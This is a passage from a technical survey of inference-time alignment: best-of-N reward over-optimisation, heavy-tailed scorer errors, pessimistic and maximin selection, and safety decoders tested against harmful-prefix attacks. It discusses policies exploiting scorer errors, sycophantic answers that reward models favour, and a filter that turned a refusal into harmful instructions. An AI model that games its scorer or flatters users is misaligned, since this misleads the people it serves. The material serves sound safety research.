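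$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q^*}\left[\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

As with the coefficients described earlier, a high value means poor coverage, but this one uses the average ratio instead of the largest. If one base answer in ten is correct and *q\** picks evenly among the correct ones, *C* is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the bound is

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

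The term *C*/*N* reflects the risk that no good answer is among the candidates. The other term arises because best-of-*N* makes each answer at most *N* times as likely. The mean squared error on selected answers is therefore at most *N*ε², and the average error is at most ε√*N*. The table uses *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| N | Too few good candidates (10/N) | Scorer's errors (0.01√N) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
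| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near N = 159. At N = 10,000 it reaches 1, the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing.

A single scorer need not follow this curve, because the errors that do the most damage vary with N. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 could mean that the scorer overrates one answer in 100 by 0.1, or one in 10,000 by 1. Suppose the overrated answers always rank first. At N = 100, the frequent small error inflates the chosen answer's score by about 0.06 on average, and the rare large one inflates it by 0.01. At N = 10,000, the small error still adds no more than 0.1, but the large one adds 0.63. Testing a scorer on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss the rare error.

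Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret much below √*C* × ε, which is 0.03 in the example. Best-of-N generally can't reach this bound, even with the ideal N, because raising N finds better candidates but also loosens the only limit on the scorer's influence. Its worst-case regret shrinks with ε to the power of two-thirds, so a scorer with a thousandth of the error lowers that regret by a factor of only 100.

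### Pessimistic selection

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates these jobs. One setting, β, limits the scorer's influence, while N determines only how much computation the decoder uses. The target distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \theta}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the scorer's number and the threshold θ makes the weights average 1. The decoder draws N answers, uses their scores to estimate θ, and then picks the answer to return by rejection sampling with these weights.

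If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. The decoder rejects the bottom 90 per cent of answers and makes the best answer 20 times as likely as it is under the base model. The decoder resembles a quantilizer, except that its weights rise steadily within the top tenth instead of all being 10. Exponential tilting can favour the top answers far more strongly, because its weights can grow exponentially with the score.

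The target is the best trade-off between score and a penalty on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio of the new probabilities to the base model's. Huang and colleagues chose this penalty because it controls how wrong the scorer can be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any output distribution *q*,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\,|\text{error}|\,\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{2}\right] \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

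Limiting the average squared ratio therefore limits the scorer's average error on the answers the decoder returns. This is pessimism in the reinforcement learning sense, because the method assumes that scores could be badly wrong on answers the base model rarely writes.

With β set to ε/√*C*, the regret is within a constant factor of the best possible and stays there as N grows. In the example, this β is about 0.003, and the method needs several hundred samples or more. But the ideal β depends on *C* and ε, which an operator rarely knows.

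Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 samples. The table shows the increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, in per cent. The best-of-N results use all 8,192 samples. Each pessimistic result uses the β that worked best, which favours that method.

| Reward model (parameters) | School word problems, best-of-N | School word problems, pessimistic | Competition problems, best-of-N | Competition problems, pessimistic |
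|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The clearest difference is with the weakest scorer on school word problems, where best-of-N made the model worse than plain sampling. Most other differences are within the margin of error. The researchers suggest this is because every answer is simply right or wrong. If *q\** also picks evenly among the right answers, the average and largest probability ratios are the same, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

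### Heavy-tailed errors and KL limits

The usual safeguard against over-optimisation is a limit or penalty on KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail completely when a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

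Suppose a decoder behaves like the base model 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining 1 per cent it returns one of the most overrated answers, a group to which the base model gives a total probability of one in 100 million. The KL divergence is only

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.13 \text{ nats}$$

The effect on the average score depends on how large the errors in that group are. If the chance of an error above *t* falls exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the errors in the group start at about 18, and the average score rises by about 0.2. If the chance falls only as $1/t^2$, the errors start at 10,000, and the average score rises by at least 100. In both cases, 99 per cent of the answers are the same as before, and the other 1 per cent are selected only because of their scoring errors.

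By moving further into the heavy tail, a policy can raise its score by any amount while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. An optimiser that maximises score minus a KL penalty will therefore do this instead of improving its answers. However, Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the penalty raises true reward when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to this behaviour. In the example, the average squared ratio is about 0.01² divided by 10⁻⁸, or 10,000, although the KL divergence is tiny. Huang and colleagues use the χ² divergence for this reason, and note that exponential tilting can fail to meet their guarantee whatever strength is chosen.

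Best-of-N can't target the overrated group as precisely, because 100 samples raise that group's probability to at most one in a million. But heavy-tailed errors still lead it to choose badly. If the errors have $1/t^2$ tails, the largest error among 100 candidates exceeds 12 about half the time. If true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 answers is only about 2.5 above average, so the decoder mostly picks the answer with the largest error. As N grows, the chosen answer's true quality falls back towards that of a plain sample.

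Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the tails looked light. That is reassuring for the models they tested, but they warn that later sources of reward could have heavier tails. Many scorers also have a fixed maximum, which rules out unlimited errors but helps little if it is far above the scores of ordinary good answers. Converting scores to ranks or capping them removes the incentive to seek extreme values, but ignores real differences in quality above the cap.

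### Success measured by win rate

Most developers of chat models don't observe a numerical true reward. They ask a judge which of two answers it prefers and report the win rate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that evaluating by win rate changes the conclusion about best-of-N. They also replace mean squared error with the share of pairs of base-model answers that the scorer ranks in the wrong order, counting each tie as half an error. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change this measure or the answer that best-of-N selects.

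With logarithms and constants dropped again, they prove that

$$\text{regret in win rate} \;\lesssim\; N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + \sum_y \max\left(0,\; q^*(y) - N p(y)\right)$$

The sum is the part of *q\** that still exceeds the base probabilities after they are multiplied by N. It falls as N grows, while the error term rises, as in the earlier example where the scorer ranks a one-in-1,000 flaw highest. That scorer misorders only about one pair in 500, yet selection makes the flaw much more common. But the paper also proves that, in the worst case, no other method can beat best-of-N with the right N by more than a logarithmic factor.

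This does not contradict the earlier result, because one paper measures success by average reward and the other by win rate. In the worst cases that Huang and colleagues construct, the scorer misjudges a few improbable answers whose true rewards are very different from the rest. These answers can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate, because an answer a hundred times better than its rival still wins only one comparison. Where answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate measure essentially the same thing, and best-of-N is close to optimal in both analyses.

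The right measure depends on the application. Win rate suits a choice between two acceptable summaries, but it is a poor guide to rare serious harm because it counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous drug dose as one loss each. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward.

Best-of-N can still over-optimise by Sriraman and Block's measure if N is too large. They propose the batch form of a quantilizer described earlier, which fixes M and returns one of the top N/M answers at random. Its regret bound has M in place of N, plus a 1/N term, so drawing more answers can't weaken the guarantee. The χ² method of Huang and colleagues can have an arbitrarily worse win rate than this simpler rule. Sriraman and Block still expect operators who can tune N to usually choose ordinary best-of-N, because their variant also needs tuning and otherwise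 performs about the same.

### Errors at every step of a search

Search applies a scorer many times per answer, and each selection is another chance to pick an overrated candidate. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling when both produced the same number of complete solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, with either a value model or a process reward model as the scorer, and counted the problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution.

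Search did better than independent sampling with a single solution but worse with 32. The table shows search's lead in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath on competition problems. Level 5 is the hardest, and in the last column neither the base model nor the scorer had trained on Level 5 problems.

| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
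| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search performed worse even though it used more computation, since it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. Generating even more did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

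To find the cause, Yu and colleagues continued each partial solution several times and called it viable if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, the base model had produced viable partial solutions at every step, but at some step the value model ranked all of them too low to be kept. This happened most often when few candidates were viable, which is common on hard problems, where guidance would be most useful.

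Independent sampling would not necessarily give a user better answers, because finding one correct solution among 32 also requires a scorer, unless a program can check them. The comparison is most relevant to code with good tests and to formal proofs, where one success is enough. In those settings, a poor step-level scorer can discard the right approach before the exact final check can run.

### Extreme scores and the maximin remedy

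*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains these failures with extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest value among many random numbers. In its model, each partial solution's score is its true value plus a bias and a normally distributed error. The search fails when the largest error among the non-viable candidates raises one of their scores above that of every viable candidate.

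Suppose viable partial solutions are better than the rest by two standard deviations of the scorer's error. If one candidate in 16 is viable, a search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate picks a non-viable one 40 per cent of the time. With one viable candidate in 64, this failure rate rises to 62 per cent, because more non-viable candidates have a chance at a lucky score. But if sampling more candidates also finds more viable ones, so that 4 of the 64 are viable, the rate drops to 20 per cent. Wider sampling is therefore harmful only when viable candidates remain scarce. The same scorer is also safer with a better base model, because more of the candidates are viable.

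A search that keeps only one partial solution and never goes back fails if it makes a single bad choice. A 5 per cent risk at each of 20 steps gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one such choice. Keeping several partial solutions helps, because the search then loses every viable one only if enough non-viable ones to fill the beam outscore them all. It helps less when similar partial solutions share the same error, because they can fill the beam at once.

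Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, chooses the set of partial solutions whose total value would be highest if the scorer's errors were as unfavourable as possible. They assume that the scorer makes similar errors on similar text. The search then maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;-\; B \sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

where *S* is the set it keeps, $s_i$ is a score, $K_{ij}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, and *B* is the assumed scale of the errors. Suppose the search can keep two solutions and *B* is 0.3. Two near-copies with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 have a penalty of 0.60 and a net value of 0.99. Two unrelated solutions with scores of 0.80 and 0.70 have a penalty of 0.42 and a net value of 1.08, so the search keeps those.

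The method takes similarities from the process reward model's internal representations and estimates *B* from how much the scores vary within each solution. It needs no training or true rewards. With 16 solutions, it added about 0.3 per cent to the running time. Joo and Klabjan report that it improved on ordinary guided beam search by 17 to 35 per cent on average, and gave the best or joint best result in 14 of 16 comparisons.

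The results in the paper's main table are more modest. Averaged over four benchmarks, the relative gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 28 per cent with 16 solutions and 3 per cent with 64. For Phi-3.5-mini it was 26 and 9 per cent. Most of this came from AIME sets of only 30 problems, where a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent is a relative gain of 88 per cent. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points over guided beam search and 0.4 to 4.4 over best-of-N. Maximin search thus seems to repair a weakness of beam search with little extra computation, but its advantage over sampling complete answers is small.

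### Remedies and what they need to know

Some remedies try to detect or reduce the errors themselves. One is to use an ensemble of reward models and select by their average or lowest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that conservative combinations of this kind nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-N. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, because the members of an ensemble often shared the same errors. If half of the error variance is common to all members, averaging five of them lowers the root-mean-square error by only 23 per cent, and the reduction cannot exceed 29 per cent however many are averaged.

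Another approach is to identify answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of it from the score:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

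where *T* gives the reward model's features and *P* the small network's prediction. The training needs prompts and sampled answers but no labels. The researchers trained the network only on school word problems, then tested it on three benchmarks with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with caution, N = 512 | Caution penalty alone, N = 512 |
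|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on school word problems. On the harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model did more harm than good.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th place and moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer up from 976th place to first. Using a network that predicted the features more accurately did not lead to better selections, apparently because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

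The remedies differ most in the information they require.

| Remedy | What the operator must know or have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several scorers with different errors | Shared errors remain |
| Soft selection | A suitable strength | A poor choice either wastes the scorer or trusts it too much |
| HedgeTune | True rewards for a calibration sample | New prompts may differ from the sample |
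| χ² pessimism | A suitable β, which depends on coverage and the scorer's error | Can be too conservative, and weak by win rate |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | A suitable M | Ignores score differences within the top group |
| Maximin search | Similarities between partial solutions, and the scale of the errors | Assumes that similar text has similar errors |
| Caution | Typical answers and access to the reward model's internal features | Penalises good answers that are unusual |

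Errors on common answers are the hardest to handle without true rewards. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief in 10 per cent of its answers, and the reward model ranks those answers highest. Other reward models trained on similar preferences may do the same, so an ensemble may not help. Caution barely penalises these answers because they are familiar. A rule that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of answers will agree with the user every time. HedgeTune would reveal the problem if its calibration sample included such prompts and the judge supplying the true rewards did not make the same error.

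## Decoding rules that avoid or stop harmful output

A decoder can use a safety score in three ways. It can subtract predicted harm from helpfulness and favour the answers with the highest resulting score. It can rule out answers whose predicted harm exceeds a set limit, however helpful they are. Or it can let the base model generate text as usual and stop the output when a classifier detects harm.

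Suppose one candidate answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 0, and another has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm of 1. If the decoder subtracts 1 point for each unit of harm, the answers score 3 and 4, so it selects the harmful one. If it subtracts 3 points, it selects the harmless one, but it would still select the harmful answer if that answer's helpfulness were 7. Requiring harm to stay below 0.5 excludes the harmful answer however helpful it is. A halting classifier doesn't compare answers, so if the base model writes the harmful one, the user gets an interrupted reply or a refusal.

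### Setting the price of harm

Operators often choose the price by trial and error. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive it from a limit on average harm. They use a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a separate cost model *c* for harm, and look for the distribution with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence whose average cost does not exceed a budget. The solution is a tilted distribution with a combined reward:

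$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda\,(r(x,y) - \kappa\, c(x,y))}$$

where λ is the steering strength and κ is the price of harm. To find κ, the operator samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts and scores them with both models. The formula gives the weight of each sample at any price, so the operator can estimate the average cost without generating new answers. That average never rises as κ rises, and a binary search finds the price at which it meets the budget.

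For example, suppose half of the base model's answers have a reward of 1 and a harm score of 1, and the other half have a reward of 0.5 and a harm score of 0. At strength 4 and a penalty weight of zero, 88 per cent of the tilted distribution's answers would be harmful. A penalty weight of about 1.05 would reduce that to 10 per cent.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless replies, with two 3-billion-parameter models. With best-of-N, harm penalties below the calibrated value let harm exceed the limit, while higher penalties met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Best-of-N performed best among the decoding methods they tried, but Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model with the same two kinds of score, did better.

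When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, best-of-N's results hardly changed whether the harm penalty was zero, 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised grading models. They may be right, but the specialised graders come from the group that produced BeaverTails, on which the researchers trained their cost model, so the graders and the cost model may apply similar standards of harm that differ from GPT-4o-mini's.

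The method controls only the average harm score. If harmful answers score 1 and all others 0, a limit of 0.01 allows one harmful answer in every hundred, and those harmful answers could all come from the same few prompts. The calculation is exact only for the tilted distribution over whole answers, which best-of-N approximates. For token-level decoders, the researchers call the calibrated penalty weight a heuristic.

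### A budget for every answer

InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, developed, applies the limit to each answer separately. A cost model gives every new token a safety cost of zero or more, and the decoder keeps track of the remaining budget. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad z_0 = d$$

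where *d* is the budget for the whole answer and $c_t$ is the cost of the latest token. Because costs are never negative, an answer that has used up its budget cannot earn it back. In the theory, the decoder treats such an answer as infinitely bad.

The safety theorem follows from this infinite loss. If a decoder had even a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding the budget, its average loss would be infinite. An optimal decoder with a finite average loss must therefore keep every answer within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". The theorem assumes that a decoder with a finite average loss exists, so it does not apply if every possible answer to some prompt exceeds the budget.

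A working system has to replace the infinite penalty with a large finite one, so the risk of breaking the budget can again be traded against helpfulness. With a penalty of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the budget adds only 0.001 to the average loss, and a slightly more helpful answer could make up for that. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the problem with an infinite penalty as the penalty grows.

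InferenceGuard searches block by block, like the blockwise selection described earlier. A small network called the critic uses the base model's internal states to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. A block's score is its predicted helpfulness if the critic gives it more than a 50 per cent chance of ending within the budget, and the large penalty otherwise. If no sampled block passes that threshold, the decoder samples again and avoids the tokens that the failed blocks used at the same positions.

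The researchers tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety-related prompts, with a budget of 10. It kept 91.04 per cent of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and 100 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3, which has. The failures on Alpaca do not contradict the theorem, because the theorem describes an optimal decoder, whereas InferenceGuard uses a learned critic to choose among a limited number of blocks.

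Both percentages depend on one cost model, from the Safe RLHF project. It defines the budget that the decoder tries to meet and is also used to check whether the finished answer met it. The 100 per cent therefore means that the search met the budget on every test prompt, as measured by the same model that guided it. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low cost, InferenceGuard can produce that answer and the test will count it as safe.

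The comparison methods subtracted a fixed penalty for harm, and some kept average harm reasonably low, but none kept every answer within the budget. The token-level method ARGS stayed safe mainly by giving very short answers. Any budget that can only shrink favors short answers. Best-of-N and beam search came closest to InferenceGuard when they tracked the budget too, so the tracking probably accounts for much of the benefit. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

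### Making safety search cheaper

Applying a safety scorer to many partial answers takes a lot of computation. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, measured the trade-off between computation and safety, using Llama 3 8B as the base model and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the scorer. In their tests, the model had to continue from a harmful opening supplied by an attacker. With about 90 trillion operations per answer, roughly 50 per cent of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, 70 per cent against beam search and 80 per cent against Monte Carlo tree search. Increasing the number of continuations in beam search from two to four lowered the attack success rate from 78 to 56 per cent but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations.

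Their method, SAFFRON, uses a scorer that, like GenARM's, rates every possible next token in a single run. They fine-tuned it from Llama Guard on 4 million scored fragments, each of which supplies the correct rating for only one next token. Some tokens never appear in this training data, so their ratings would be arbitrary. The search excludes these tokens and any to which the base model assigns a low probability. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts when every defence had the same amount of computation.

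| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Beam search | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-N | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| SAFFRON | 17.5 | 40.9 |

SAFFRON needed about 60 trillion operations to bring the attack success rate down to about 40 per cent, far fewer than the roughly 190 trillion the best alternative needed. But a defence that fails four times in ten is not sufficient on its own. Even with 64 partial answers in the beam, a third of attacks on the harder set succeeded.

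The outputs were also at most 32 tokens long, so the test could not detect a reply that began with a refusal and turned harmful later. The scorer imitates Llama Guard's judgement of the text so far and, unlike a value model, does not learn to predict whether a harmless-looking opening will lead to harmful text.

### Filtering tokens by their value

Most steering methods change answers that were already safe. Token-level controlled decoding, for example, alters the wording even when no likely continuation is harmful. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, designed a rule that intervenes less. Their reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, so the value *V* of a fragment is the probability that the base model will finish it safely. The decoder removes every next token whose value is below a threshold *c* and rescales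 the rest:

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{V(x, y_{\le t}) \ge c\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Of all distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's. The table compares it with controlled decoding for three invented tokens.

| Next token | Value | Base model | Filter, *c* = 0.5 | Controlled decoding, strength 2 |
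|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.666 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.268 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.066 |

The filter removes the risky third token and keeps the other two in their original ratio of 5 to 3. Controlled decoding leaves the third token some probability and changes the ratio of the two safe ones. If all three tokens had passed the threshold, the filter would have changed nothing.

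With exact values, filtering can never lower the chance of a safe answer, because removing the lowest values from an average raises it. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that every fragment the filter allows has at least a probability *c* of ending safely. An exact filter with any threshold above zero would in fact block every unsafe answer, because a finished unsafe answer has a value of 0 and the filter would reject its last token. The decoder would not get stuck, because a fragment's value is the average of the values one token later, so if the fragment passes the threshold, at least one next token does too. In practice, every unsafe answer that gets through comes from errors in the estimated values or from a fallback rule that the decoder uses when no sampled token passes.

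### A limit on needless interventions

Sometimes the value dips below the threshold in the middle of an answer that would have ended safely, and the filter then changes an answer that needed no correction. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability *s*, and the values are exact, then

$$\Pr(V \text{ ever falls below } c \mid \text{the answer ends safely}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}$$

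To see why, suppose we have 1,000 answers to a prompt that the base model answers safely 90 per cent of the time, so 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. We mark each answer when its value first falls below a threshold of 0.5. Since the values are exact, more than half of the marked answers must end unsafely. Only 100 answers are unsafe, so at most 100 safe ones can be marked, which is 11 per cent of the 900. With a threshold of 0.1, more than nine in ten marked answers must end unsafely, so at most 11 safe answers can be marked, or 1.2 per cent.

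The published proof treats the same fact as a fair game. It follows the ratio

$$S_t = \frac{1 - V_t}{V_t} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$$

which starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. If we look only at answers that end safely, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its current value, so it is a martingale. Ville's inequality says that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has at most a 1/*k* chance of ever reaching *k*, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding £10. The value falls below *c* exactly when the ratio exceeds $\frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$, and this gives the bound.

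| Threshold | Prompt answered safely 99% of the time | 90% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11% | No limit |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 44% | No limit |

The limit is therefore tight for ordinary prompts and loose for prompts that often lead to harm, where an operator would usually accept more intervention.

### Calibration and the fallback

A real decoder has only estimated values. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network on the base model's internal states to predict whether the finished answer would be safe. The network separated safe answers from unsafe ones well, but its predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so the formula above does not apply to it directly.

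They restore a guarantee with conformal risk control, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how good the scorer is. The operator collects safe answers that the base model wrote to fresh prompts and records the lowest estimated value each one reached. The operator then sets the threshold as high as possible without disturbing more than the permitted share of these answers, with a small correction for the sample size. With 860 safe answers and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, the threshold can exceed the lowest value of at most 42 of them. The chance of a needless intervention on a new safe answer from the same source is then at most 5 per cent.

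This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed harm. A filter that scored answers at random would protect nobody but still meet the guarantee, because the procedure would choose a threshold low enough to leave most safe answers alone.

During decoding, the system draws up to 40 candidates for each token from the base model and keeps the first whose estimated value meets the threshold. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimated value. The next table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. For comparison, the judge rated 84 per cent of the unsteered model's answers safe.

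| Permitted rate of needless interventions | Answers left unchanged | Rated safe | Rated helpful | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

At the strictest limit on interventions, the filter had no measurable benefit. It changed about 17 per cent of answers, and safe answers can account for only about 4 of those percentage points, so most of the changed answers were presumably unsafe originally. Many must have stayed unsafe after the change. To bring the safe share above 93 per cent, the operator had to let the filter change up to 45 per cent of safe answers.

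Intervening can also make the output more harmful. In one published example, the base model would have declined to explain how to make drug paraphernalia. The filter rejected a token in that refusal, and the new continuation gave an overview of how people make it. This can happen because the filter checks only whether each estimated value is high enough and does not compare the new continuation with the one it replaced.

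The fallback was rare except at the loosest setting, where it occurred in most cases. Drawing 10 or 80 candidates instead of 40 made no clear difference to safety or helpfulness. An operator who wants a strict rule could end the answer whenever all candidates fail, which would turn the filter into a halting system.

### Comparison with other token-level methods

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS on three base models and three datasets, using the same estimated values for all four methods. CARDS accepts or rejects sampled tokens with a probability that depends on their value, and its target value rises as the answer gets longer.

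The filter's answers stayed much closer to the base model's than those of the other methods, which changed every answer. They were also the closest at a given level of safety. The filter's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the other methods' and sometimes better, though not better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The filter differed most from the other methods on answers that were already safe, which the other methods tended to make worse.

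The researchers also added random noise to the estimated values. In this test, they compared the filter only with controlled decoding. The table gives the percentage of safe answers without noise and with the most noise they tried, which had twice the standard deviation of the values.

| Dataset | Unsteered | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
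|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The filter was ahead in 14 of 15 settings, counting the intermediate noise levels. But it was already ahead without noise, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it lost six points with noise while controlled decoding lost none. The results show that the filter remains useful with a noisy scorer, not that noise harms it less. Controlled decoding also ran at a strength of 0.2, where even the largest possible difference in value multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so the accuracy of the values has little effect on its results.

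The more serious weakness is that one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both labelled the training answers as safe or unsafe and judged the results. If it labels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the value network learns the same error, and the evaluation cannot reveal it. The researchers agreed with the model's judgements on 91 per cent of 280 examples, after adjusting its instructions by hand to improve agreement with human labels. Those instructions treat any explicit slur as unsafe, even in an answer that quotes it as a word to avoid, so the filter may also suppress some useful explanations.

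### Following a safety-trained model

A decoder can also take its safety signal from a second language model instead of a score. In SafeDecoding, a 2024 method that Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, describe, the second model is a copy of the base model with extra safety training. The decoder moves each next-token probability towards this expert's:

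$$q(v) = p(v) + \alpha\left(p_e(v) - p(v)\right)$$

Suppose a harmful request leads the base model to open with "Sure" 60 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 10 per cent, while the expert opens with "Sure" 5 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 80 per cent. At α = 0.9, the decoder would open with "Sure" about 10 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 73 per cent.

According to Shen and colleagues, a successor called Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding uses a smaller expert and adjusts α during the answer. Their own method interferes even less with the base model. At each token, it measures how much the two models' predictions differ and adds this to a running total that gradually decays. The decoder follows the expert only when the total passes a threshold, and then resets the total. This makes the correction respond to sustained differences rather than to one surprising word. Before answering, the base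 model rates how risky the prompt is, and the method sets α to 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for others.

They report that this was safer than earlier methods in most combinations of model and attack. Qwen3 was already so well aligned that there was little to improve. None of these methods guarantees safe output. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of danger, since a 1-billion-parameter expert may also disagree with a larger model because it knows less. This may be why the correction is so weak on prompts that seem safe.

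### Stopping an answer as it is written

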